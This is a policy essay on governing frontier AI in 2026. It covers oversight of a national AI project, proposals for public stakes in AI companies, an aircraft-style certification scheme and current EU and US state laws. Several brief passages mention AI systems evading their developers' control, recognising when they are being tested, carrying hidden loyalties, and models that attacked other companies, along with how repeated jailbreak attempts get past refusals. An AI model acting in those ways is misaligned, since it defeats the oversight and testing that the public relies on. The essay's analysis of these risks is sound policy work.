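Most of these safeguards depend on people outside the project. A president who could dismiss board members at will could replace a board that opposed him. Congress could object only if it knew enough about the project. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Harry Truman did not learn its details until he became president. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, which would at least let legislators know who was in charge.

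Forethought suggests limiting what the project could do. The project might only train the basic models and test their safety, and be required to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Congress could also forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. These rules would spread the benefits and keep some expertise outside the government. But the project would share its models only as long as the rule lasted, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive. Forethought has not seen a design that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its limits once it became powerful enough.

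The emergency halts and the channel for objections also need a large technical staff who understand the models and will speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to automate its own research with AI, and wants the board to limit the authority of those systems. If the project still automated most of the work, few employees would be left to notice a secret loyalty or call for a halt.

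## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

A single national project would put officials in charge of building the most capable models. Other proposals from 2026 would leave the existing AI companies in place and change who owns them. The smallest would give the government 5% of OpenAI, and the largest would seize the whole industry.

### From confiscation to a 5% stake

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes that the US government take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He wrote this in early November, after many readers mistook his column of a few days earlier for a call to bail the companies out. He treats the takeover as a question of sovereignty and says the government could use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

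The US government probably can't use the Defense Production Act to take over AI companies, because the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. Confiscation would also hurt pension funds and small savers, not just oligarchs, because they own shares in listed AI companies.

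Daalder suggests that Anthropic's investors sell the company to the European Union instead of listing its shares, because he thinks the EU has shown a real commitment to regulation and safety. He admits that the idea sounds outlandish. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, several times the EU's annual budget of a little under €200 billion. A US president can also block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and the US government, which restricts chip exports, would be very unlikely to allow the sale of a leading developer.

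U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 to the fund. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

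The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including the classes with extra votes that let founders such as Mark Zuckerberg control their companies. A seven-person commission would cast the fund's votes and name as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder resolution but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. The directors it named would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced profit.

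OpenAI proposed the smallest stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. By July 2026 he was suggesting that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a special investment vehicle (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth about $43 billion. The talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

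| Proposal | Public stake | Control | What the owners would get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | All of the AI companies | Complete | Nothing | An essay, with no bill behind it |
| Daalder | All of Anthropic, held by the EU | Complete, over one company | The sale price | No known offer, and Anthropic has listed its shares |
| Sanders | 50% of each large AI company | Half the votes, and seats on the board | Nothing | In a Senate committee |
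| OpenAI talks | 5% of OpenAI and perhaps of its rivals | Not settled | Nothing, since the companies would volunteer | No deal announced |

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill on 18 June, and it had not advanced by August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will expire with the present Congress in early January. He could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control, but would still need a president willing to sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

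None of these proposals would create a full monopoly. Even Ackerman's would leave foreign developers and published models out of the government's reach.

### Safety, profits and democratic control

Sanders gives several reasons for his plan in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He fears that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results. He also argues that the public deserves a share of the money because developers trained their models on humanity's collective work, and that a few billionaires should not decide the future without democratic input.

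These aims require different powers. Sharing profits requires only a claim on the companies' income or value, which a tax can provide. Safety requires the power to stop any company from making a dangerous release, including a new company with no public shareholder. Democratic control requires that the people who use this power answer to voters, which depends more on how officials are appointed and supervised than on how many shares the government holds.

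Sanders cites the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents, and they are good ones for sharing wealth but poor ones for controlling companies, because neither government uses its fund to decide when oil companies drill. Norway's fund invests only abroad and holds no more than a small minority of any company's shares. Alaska's is a diversified portfolio that pays residents a yearly dividend.

Altman's proposal is almost entirely about money. A 5% stake is modest even for that purpose, since the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. Shares do have an advantage over that tax when a company is growing fast but making a loss, because the company pays no tax on profits but its shares may still rise in value.

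### What an owner can stop and what it earns

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the size of a public stake affects safety. Suppose an AI company can release a model now or spend several months fixing a flaw. Releasing it now would add $10 billion in profit but cause the public an expected $12 billion in harm. The company's private owners would gain from releasing it now unless the victims could make them pay.

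| Government's stake | Its share of the extra profit | Can it stop the release as an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No |
| 5%, non-voting | $0.5 billion | No |
| 5%, voting | $0.5 billion | No, the other owners have 95% of the votes |
| 60%, voting | $6 billion | Yes, if it gives up the $6 billion |

A government that owned a majority stake and cared fully about its citizens would still delay the release, because the harm to them is twice its share of the profit. But the profit arrives this year, while the harm is uncertain and might come after the next election. If officials counted less than half of the harm, an immediate release would look worthwhile to them. With a 5% stake, they would have to ignore about 96% of the harm before it looked worthwhile, but they would need a regulator's powers to stop the release.

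Sanders's payments would give voters the same temptation. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion and promises a yearly payout of 5%, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost a family of four about $400 a year. If the commission kept its shares, the companies would have to pay out about 5% of their value in dividends every year, while large American companies average a little over 1%. Commissioners who had promised these payments would find it hard to vote for measures that reduced sales.

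China's tobacco industry shows how owning a company can conflict with regulating it. The same officials run the tobacco regulator and the state company that sells nearly all of the country's cigarettes. The company is one of the government's largest sources of revenue. China has been slow to restrict smoking, and about half of its men smoke. Governments that only tax private tobacco companies face a similar temptation to protect their revenue, but they aren't also responsible for selling the cigarettes.

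The usual remedy is to separate the owner from the regulator, as Congress did when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has a separate agency for safety on the rigs. This arrangement works well for preventing accidents, but the agency isn't responsible for reducing the amount of oil Norway sells. An AI regulator might have to keep the most profitable product off the market, which would bring it into conflict with the finance ministry much more often than Norway's safety agency.

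### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control of an AI company gradually, without announcing a takeover, in a process called soft nationalisation. It first becomes an important customer and writes conditions into its contracts. Because the company now handles secrets, officials require vetted staff and guarded data centres, and they may ask to approve new models before release. The government then invests in the company, which gives it a financial reason to protect the company and perhaps a say in its plans.

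Some of what these proposals describe has already happened in the United States. The Department of War punished Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, and Axios reported that in July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. According to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies by about the start of December. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but it has not approved these purchases as a programme.

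The US government's largest such stake is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby cite a *New York Times* report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel as a supplier. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants similar help, since investors would worry less about OpenAI's losses if the government were helping it find customers. A stake offered for that reason would give the company and the government influence over each other.

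Officials can sway a company's decisions without owning any of its shares. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct, reportedly after intense lobbying by the White House (Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026)). President Trump has since said it is probably not too late for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

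Gradual control may weaken premise 4, the claim that the state is a safer holder than the alternatives, more than an open takeover would. A law like Sanders's would at least state who casts the government's votes and require them to publish how they voted. When an official influences a company through phone calls and contract terms, voters may never find out, and a court has no clear decision to review.

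### China's special shares

China has gone further with much smaller stakes. Since about 2020, state investors have bought roughly 1% of certain subsidiaries of private internet companies, with special rights attached, in holdings that foreigners often call golden shares. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The buyer gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose an official with a background in propaganda. A similar deal at the social network Weibo reportedly included a veto over some content decisions.

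A 1% stake earns the state almost nothing, so it creates little of the conflict of interest that a majority owner faces. The state's control comes from the rights attached to the stake. In theory, a government could protect the public with a single share that let it veto the release of any model that failed a safety test.

It is hard to tell how much control these shares add, because the Chinese state can already pressure companies through licences, investigations and the Communist Party's committees inside them. In 2020 regulators needed no golden share to stop the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing two days before trading was due to begin. China has used its shares largely to supervise what people can read and watch, which is what critics of state control fear.

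The US government has a golden share too, in U.S. Steel, which it got in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. It has used its position to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, which had more to do with jobs than with national security, the usual justification for such a share. A licensing law could give officials the same veto over dangerous AI models, while applying equally to every developer and letting companies challenge a refusal in court.

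### Thierer's objections and the replies

In June 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued against every kind of government stake, whether proposed by socialists, nationalists or the AI companies themselves. He thinks markets discover good ideas by letting many firms try and fail, and that officials who own some of those firms will start picking winners. This objection applies well to a stake in OpenAI alone, but Sanders's fund would hold the same share of every large company and so would have no reason to favour one. An owner of half the industry also gains little when one company overtakes another, which might slow the race that makes people doubt private developers.

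The American Action Forum sees a danger in common ownership, because a common owner can profit if rivals stop competing on price. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. But a joint pause by all the leading developers would also be coordination, so the ban might prevent the safety measure that a common owner is best placed to bring about.

Thierer also expects cronyism. He quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on politicians who use state companies for patronage. He also quotes Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped to abolish the US airline regulator after concluding that it served the airlines. Sanders's bill tries to prevent cronyism. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years, no more than four could belong to one party, and the fund could not bail out a failing company.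 The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since Trump has dismissed members of other commissions despite similar protections.

Thierer credits American leadership in AI to private investment and warns against copying authoritarian rivals. China complicates his argument, because Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has taken money from several state-backed funds and still builds some of the best open-weight models in the world. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that, among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture funding, 71% got the government money first. But these are mostly minority investments, so they don't show that an industry would thrive if the state owned half of it. Under Sanders's bill, a company would have to issue another share to the fund for every share it later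 sold to investors or gave to an employee, which would make it much harder to raise money and hire.

Thierer's most serious objection is that public ownership could threaten free speech. People increasingly get information from AI models, and a government with seats on the board could press a company to favour some views and suppress others. The best reply is that governments can apply this pressure without owning a stake in the company. Thierer himself cites Brendan Carr, the head of the US communications regulator, who has threatened private broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage.

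Full state ownership might even give an AI company's users some legal protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress created, must respect the First Amendment, which does not bind private companies. The ruling depended partly on the government's permanent right to appoint a majority of Amtrak's directors, so it might not cover a company in which the government had only half the votes, or a golden share. Users of such a company could then face political pressure from officials without being able to sue the company for censorship.

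## Aircraft certification and the proposal to approve AI models the same way

Strict regulation is the main alternative to public ownership, and aircraft makers face some of the strictest. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments treat frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. Aviation is the best evidence against premise 2, because it shows that rules can make private holders safe enough. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US airlines carried billions of passengers, and no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

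### How an aircraft gets approved

An aircraft maker first applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The maker and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Certifying the design of a new airliner usually takes five to nine years. Even a prototype needs an experimental certificate before it flies. The maker then needs a production certificate, which confirms that its factory can build accurate copies of the approved design, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate. American car makers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles.

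Makers and airlines must report serious defects after delivery. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which shares the lessons without naming them. The National Transportation Safety Board, independent of the FAA since 1975, investigates accidents and often criticises the FAA. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day.

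### One failure in a billion hours

Under FAA rules, a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may be able to cause it. The agency's guidance puts the limit at about one in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure. Regulators derived this number from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

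1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers could not show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours of flight. To be 95% confident of this, they would need about three billion hours without that failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

Engineers measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit of once in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a shared cause that disables both computers, the rate rises to once in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of the analysis looking for shared causes, such as two cables in the same duct.

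Software doesn't wear out, so regulators require a strict process rather than assigning a probability to its bugs. For the most critical programs, the maker must trace the code back to written requirements and test every decision in it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

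A calculated failure risk of one in a billion is unreliable if it rests on a wrong assumption about how people behave. Boeing's safety analysis did not class an MCAS failure as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and the company did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful late in development and left it out of the pilots' manual.

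The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of the checking for the 737 MAX. A House committee concluded in September 2020 that these employees had conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

The FAA also reacted slowly. After the first crash, it estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later, after most other countries. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

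In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Aircraft manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical features, and it must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. Managers who put undue pressure on those employees face fines. Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers because the agency had said that doing it all itself would take about 10,000 more staff.

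The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that a respected regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates. It is weaker evidence for state ownership. The Soviet state owned the aircraft designers, the factories and the airline Aeroflot, which had a considerably worse safety record in the 1970s than large Western airlines, though it also flew in harsher conditions.

### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed

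Amodei's company, Anthropic, had previously supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. He explains that rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the important ones. He says that under Anthropic's voluntary policy, requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would regularly examine their most capable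 models and unredacted risk reports, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

Under the framework, lawmakers could block a dangerous model in several ways. An agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use.

| Stage | Aircraft | AI models under Anthropic's framework |
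|---|---|---|
| Before testing | The FAA issues an experimental certificate | The developer needs no permission |
| Before release | The FAA must approve the design | The developer may release the model unless the agency or a court blocks it |
| Each copy | The FAA certifies the factory and each aircraft | No check, since copies are identical |
| After an incident | Makers and airlines report it, and a separate board investigates accidents | The developer reports it within 15 days, with no separate investigator |
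| Withdrawal | The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type | The agency or a court can restrict access in extreme cases |

The second row shows the most important difference. An airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it, whereas a model would go on sale unless someone blocked it. Amodei's comparison with aircraft therefore suggests a stricter system than his company's text would create.

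Several options in the framework would limit political abuse. The agency might have to ask a court for each order, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment. These limits partly answer Patel's worry that officials could use safety powers as a pretext. But the limit to listed violations would also prevent the agency from acting on secret evidence of a danger that the evaluator had missed. Political pressure can also help a company. The day before the United States grounded the MAX, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft.

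### The threshold of 50 people

The June framework refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends a definition in line with SB 53, a 2025 California law. That law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. News reports describe a power to block models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but the framework itself does not contain that number.

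The number does appear in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, the government could block a model only if the risk of such harm was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt it.

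The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about one more crash every three years. A regulator that had to prove imminent danger to a judge might have struggled to ground the plane even if it had wanted to.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* points out that this contradicts Anthropic's position in June, when it opposed overriding state law without a strong federal replacement. It also reports that the Trump administration forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month, which may explain why the draft restricts other agencies. Safety advocates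 complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Rival proposals differ mainly in who can refuse approval. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examines OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block one. A House bill would have the National Security Agency evaluate models instead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would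 license companies rather than models, much as the government charters national banks.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, and eventually perhaps an agency | An agency, directly or through a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
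| OpenAI's plan, June | CAISI | Nobody, and the developer may proceed if CAISI misses its deadline |
| American AI Security Act, November | The National Security Agency, within 30 to 60 days | The developer must generally follow the agency's recommendations, but may proceed if the review is late |
| Jayapal's charter framework, October | Government testing facilities | The government, which must approve high-risk systems |

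A deadline keeps a slow agency from blocking a model by neglect, but it also means an understaffed agency would block nothing. The FAA has no such deadline, so a late review delays the aircraft.

### What could replace a failure rate

AI has no equivalent of aviation's target of one in a billion flight hours. A regulator could set one, such as requiring the yearly probability of an event that would kill a million people to be below 1 in 20,000, which would keep expected deaths below 50 a year. But nobody can currently show that a model meets such a target. Khan notes that the field has no accepted way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI's plan would leave CAISI to develop one with the companies it would evaluate.

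Aircraft certification relies on parts that engineers can test separately. A neural network does not divide into parts with known functions and failure rates. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so running two gives little of the protection that two independent computers give an aircraft.

Unlike aircraft faults, attacks on an AI model are deliberate attempts to get past its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, which may complicate testing.

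In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) find similar problems with copying drug approval. They doubt that regulators can easily define the product or estimate how likely its harms are. A developer can give a model new tools or retrain it within weeks, and each change may create new dangers. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate for the original 737, so the MAX received less scrutiny than a new design would have.

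A regulator could still do for AI roughly what aviation regulators do for software, by requiring a careful process and a written argument that the model is safe. It could also approve a model because it lacks a dangerous ability, without estimating how often the safeguards fail. This second approach works well for weak models, but the most capable models are the hardest to approve this way.

### Harm before release

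An AI model can do harm before its release, whereas an aircraft in a hangar endangers few outsiders. The models that attacked other companies in July 2026 were still being tested. Someone could also steal an unreleased model's weights, or its developer could use the model to speed up its own research or, as Cotra fears, to gain power.

Anthropic's framework covers some of this by requiring developers to protect their weights and report on any internal model that is substantially riskier than those they sell. But developers could still train and use such a model without approval. The FAA controls the equivalent stage through its experimental certificates. The closest match for AI is the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project, which would need the board's approval before training a more capable model. A regulator could impose the same check on private companies, so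 this gap in the framework is a reason to require approval earlier, but not necessarily a reason for public ownership.

Closed models are easier to withdraw than aircraft, because the developer can switch them off within minutes without stranding passengers. A model cannot be withdrawn once its weights have been published.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, partly because certifying a new one is so expensive. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could likewise impose costs that hold back start-ups about to reach the frontier. Anthropic's thresholds reduce this danger, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an evaluation.

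Keeping the examiner independent is harder. The June framework suggests that a common fund could pay evaluators and that the government could assign them at random in important cases, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. The October draft would let developers pay evaluators directly if the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

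There is good evidence that the arrangement matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI risks are harder to recheck than factory pollution, but the experiment supports the June version over the October one.

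The government could also examine the models itself. Khan thinks this might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours audits and incident reports under government oversight, which would need fewer officials. The Boeing 737 MAX shows a risk of that approach, since overseers with too little expertise may miss a company's wrong assumptions.

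### Whether a licence can be enforced

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think licensing would fail because bad actors would ignore it (AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*). Monitoring data centres would require more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. They cite image recognition, where the computing power needed to reach a given performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They argue that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

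Anthropic's threshold already has this problem, since it would exempt the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which falls below it by Epoch's estimate. Anthropic accepts that lawmakers may have to replace the threshold with one based on capability. Foreign developers are also a difficulty, because blocking downloads of an unapproved model is much harder than keeping an unapproved foreign airliner out of American airports, which the FAA can do.

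Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so thousands of apps would share the same model and its security flaws. This is hard to reconcile with their first objection, because a licence that anyone can evade would not protect large companies from much competition. The objections could both be partly true if honest small firms paid for compliance while criminals ignored the law. But an approval system would still be useful if it bound only the few companies that build the newest models, because it would cover new dangers where they are likely to appear first and give defenders time to prepare.

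A licensing requirement would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some model code or output but does not rule out licensing. Officials would need to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, so that the developer knows when it is entitled to a fair hearing. The Bernstein case suggests that the rules should also include a deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal.

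### A company proposing rules for its own market

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the proposal as both public policy and a way to win investors' confidence before Anthropic listed its shares.

Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is a fair point about Amodei's warnings, but less so about his remedy. Before 2026 he supported disclosure and had mixed feelings about a stricter California bill. By the time he called for a power to block models, his company was among the leaders. He says the evidence changed his mind, and it may well have, but the consistency of his warnings can't prove it.

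Companies' motives for supporting a rule are a poor guide to whether it would work. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes how Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in ChatGPT's early days. OpenAI's 2026 plan has an evaluator that cannot block anything. Anthropic's position weakened between June and October. Congress could use the companies' technical knowledge, as the FAA uses Boeing's, but it should write the power to block into law and choose the examiners itself.

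### If AI comes to resemble nuclear material

Amodei also compares AI to weaponisable nuclear material. He thinks this comparison may fit the most powerful systems "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He does not specify these measures because he thinks it would be a mistake to write rules for dangers whose form is still unclear.

He does not say how anyone would recognise that this point had come. A law could name the evidence in advance, such as a test result showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Otherwise, the decision would probably come after an accident or during a political crisis.

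Daalder takes Amodei's remark as grounds for state ownership, but American nuclear law lets privately owned plants handle some material that could be used in a bomb. Two such plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, turn highly enriched uranium into fuel for navy reactors under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with armed guards and strict accounting for the material. A similar licence for AI would apply from the start of training and cover storage and internal use as well as release. It would be far stricter than anything in Anthropic's framework, but the companies could remain private.

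## What the AI laws of 2026 let governments do

By December 2026 no American or European law made developers get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Existing laws mostly required companies to write and publish a safety plan and report serious accidents. The European Union had gone furthest, because its officials could order a model off the market.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

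These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are insufficient, examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027 at the earliest, but it kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

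A developer doesn't need approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually step in after the release, much as NHTSA does with cars. By then the model may have been in use for weeks, or its weights may already be public.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Epoch's speculative estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the American one. The state laws may still cover GPT-5, because they also count computation spent on later retraining.

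Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties that SB 53 imposes on large developers. They must publish a safety framework and post a report on each new frontier model before offering it to third parties. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk and, normally within 15 days, reports of critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights and governs internal use of its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

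The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a missing framework or an unreported incident (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*). Breaking the company's own framework is also a violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine the same company $600 million.

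New York requires the same frameworks and model reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has broad power to write further rules. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without new legislation. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

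The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amended Act closely follows California's law and does not include the ban.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The attorney general can seek the same maximum fines as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework, a developer with a vague framework could pass easily,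 while one that had promised strict precautions might fail.

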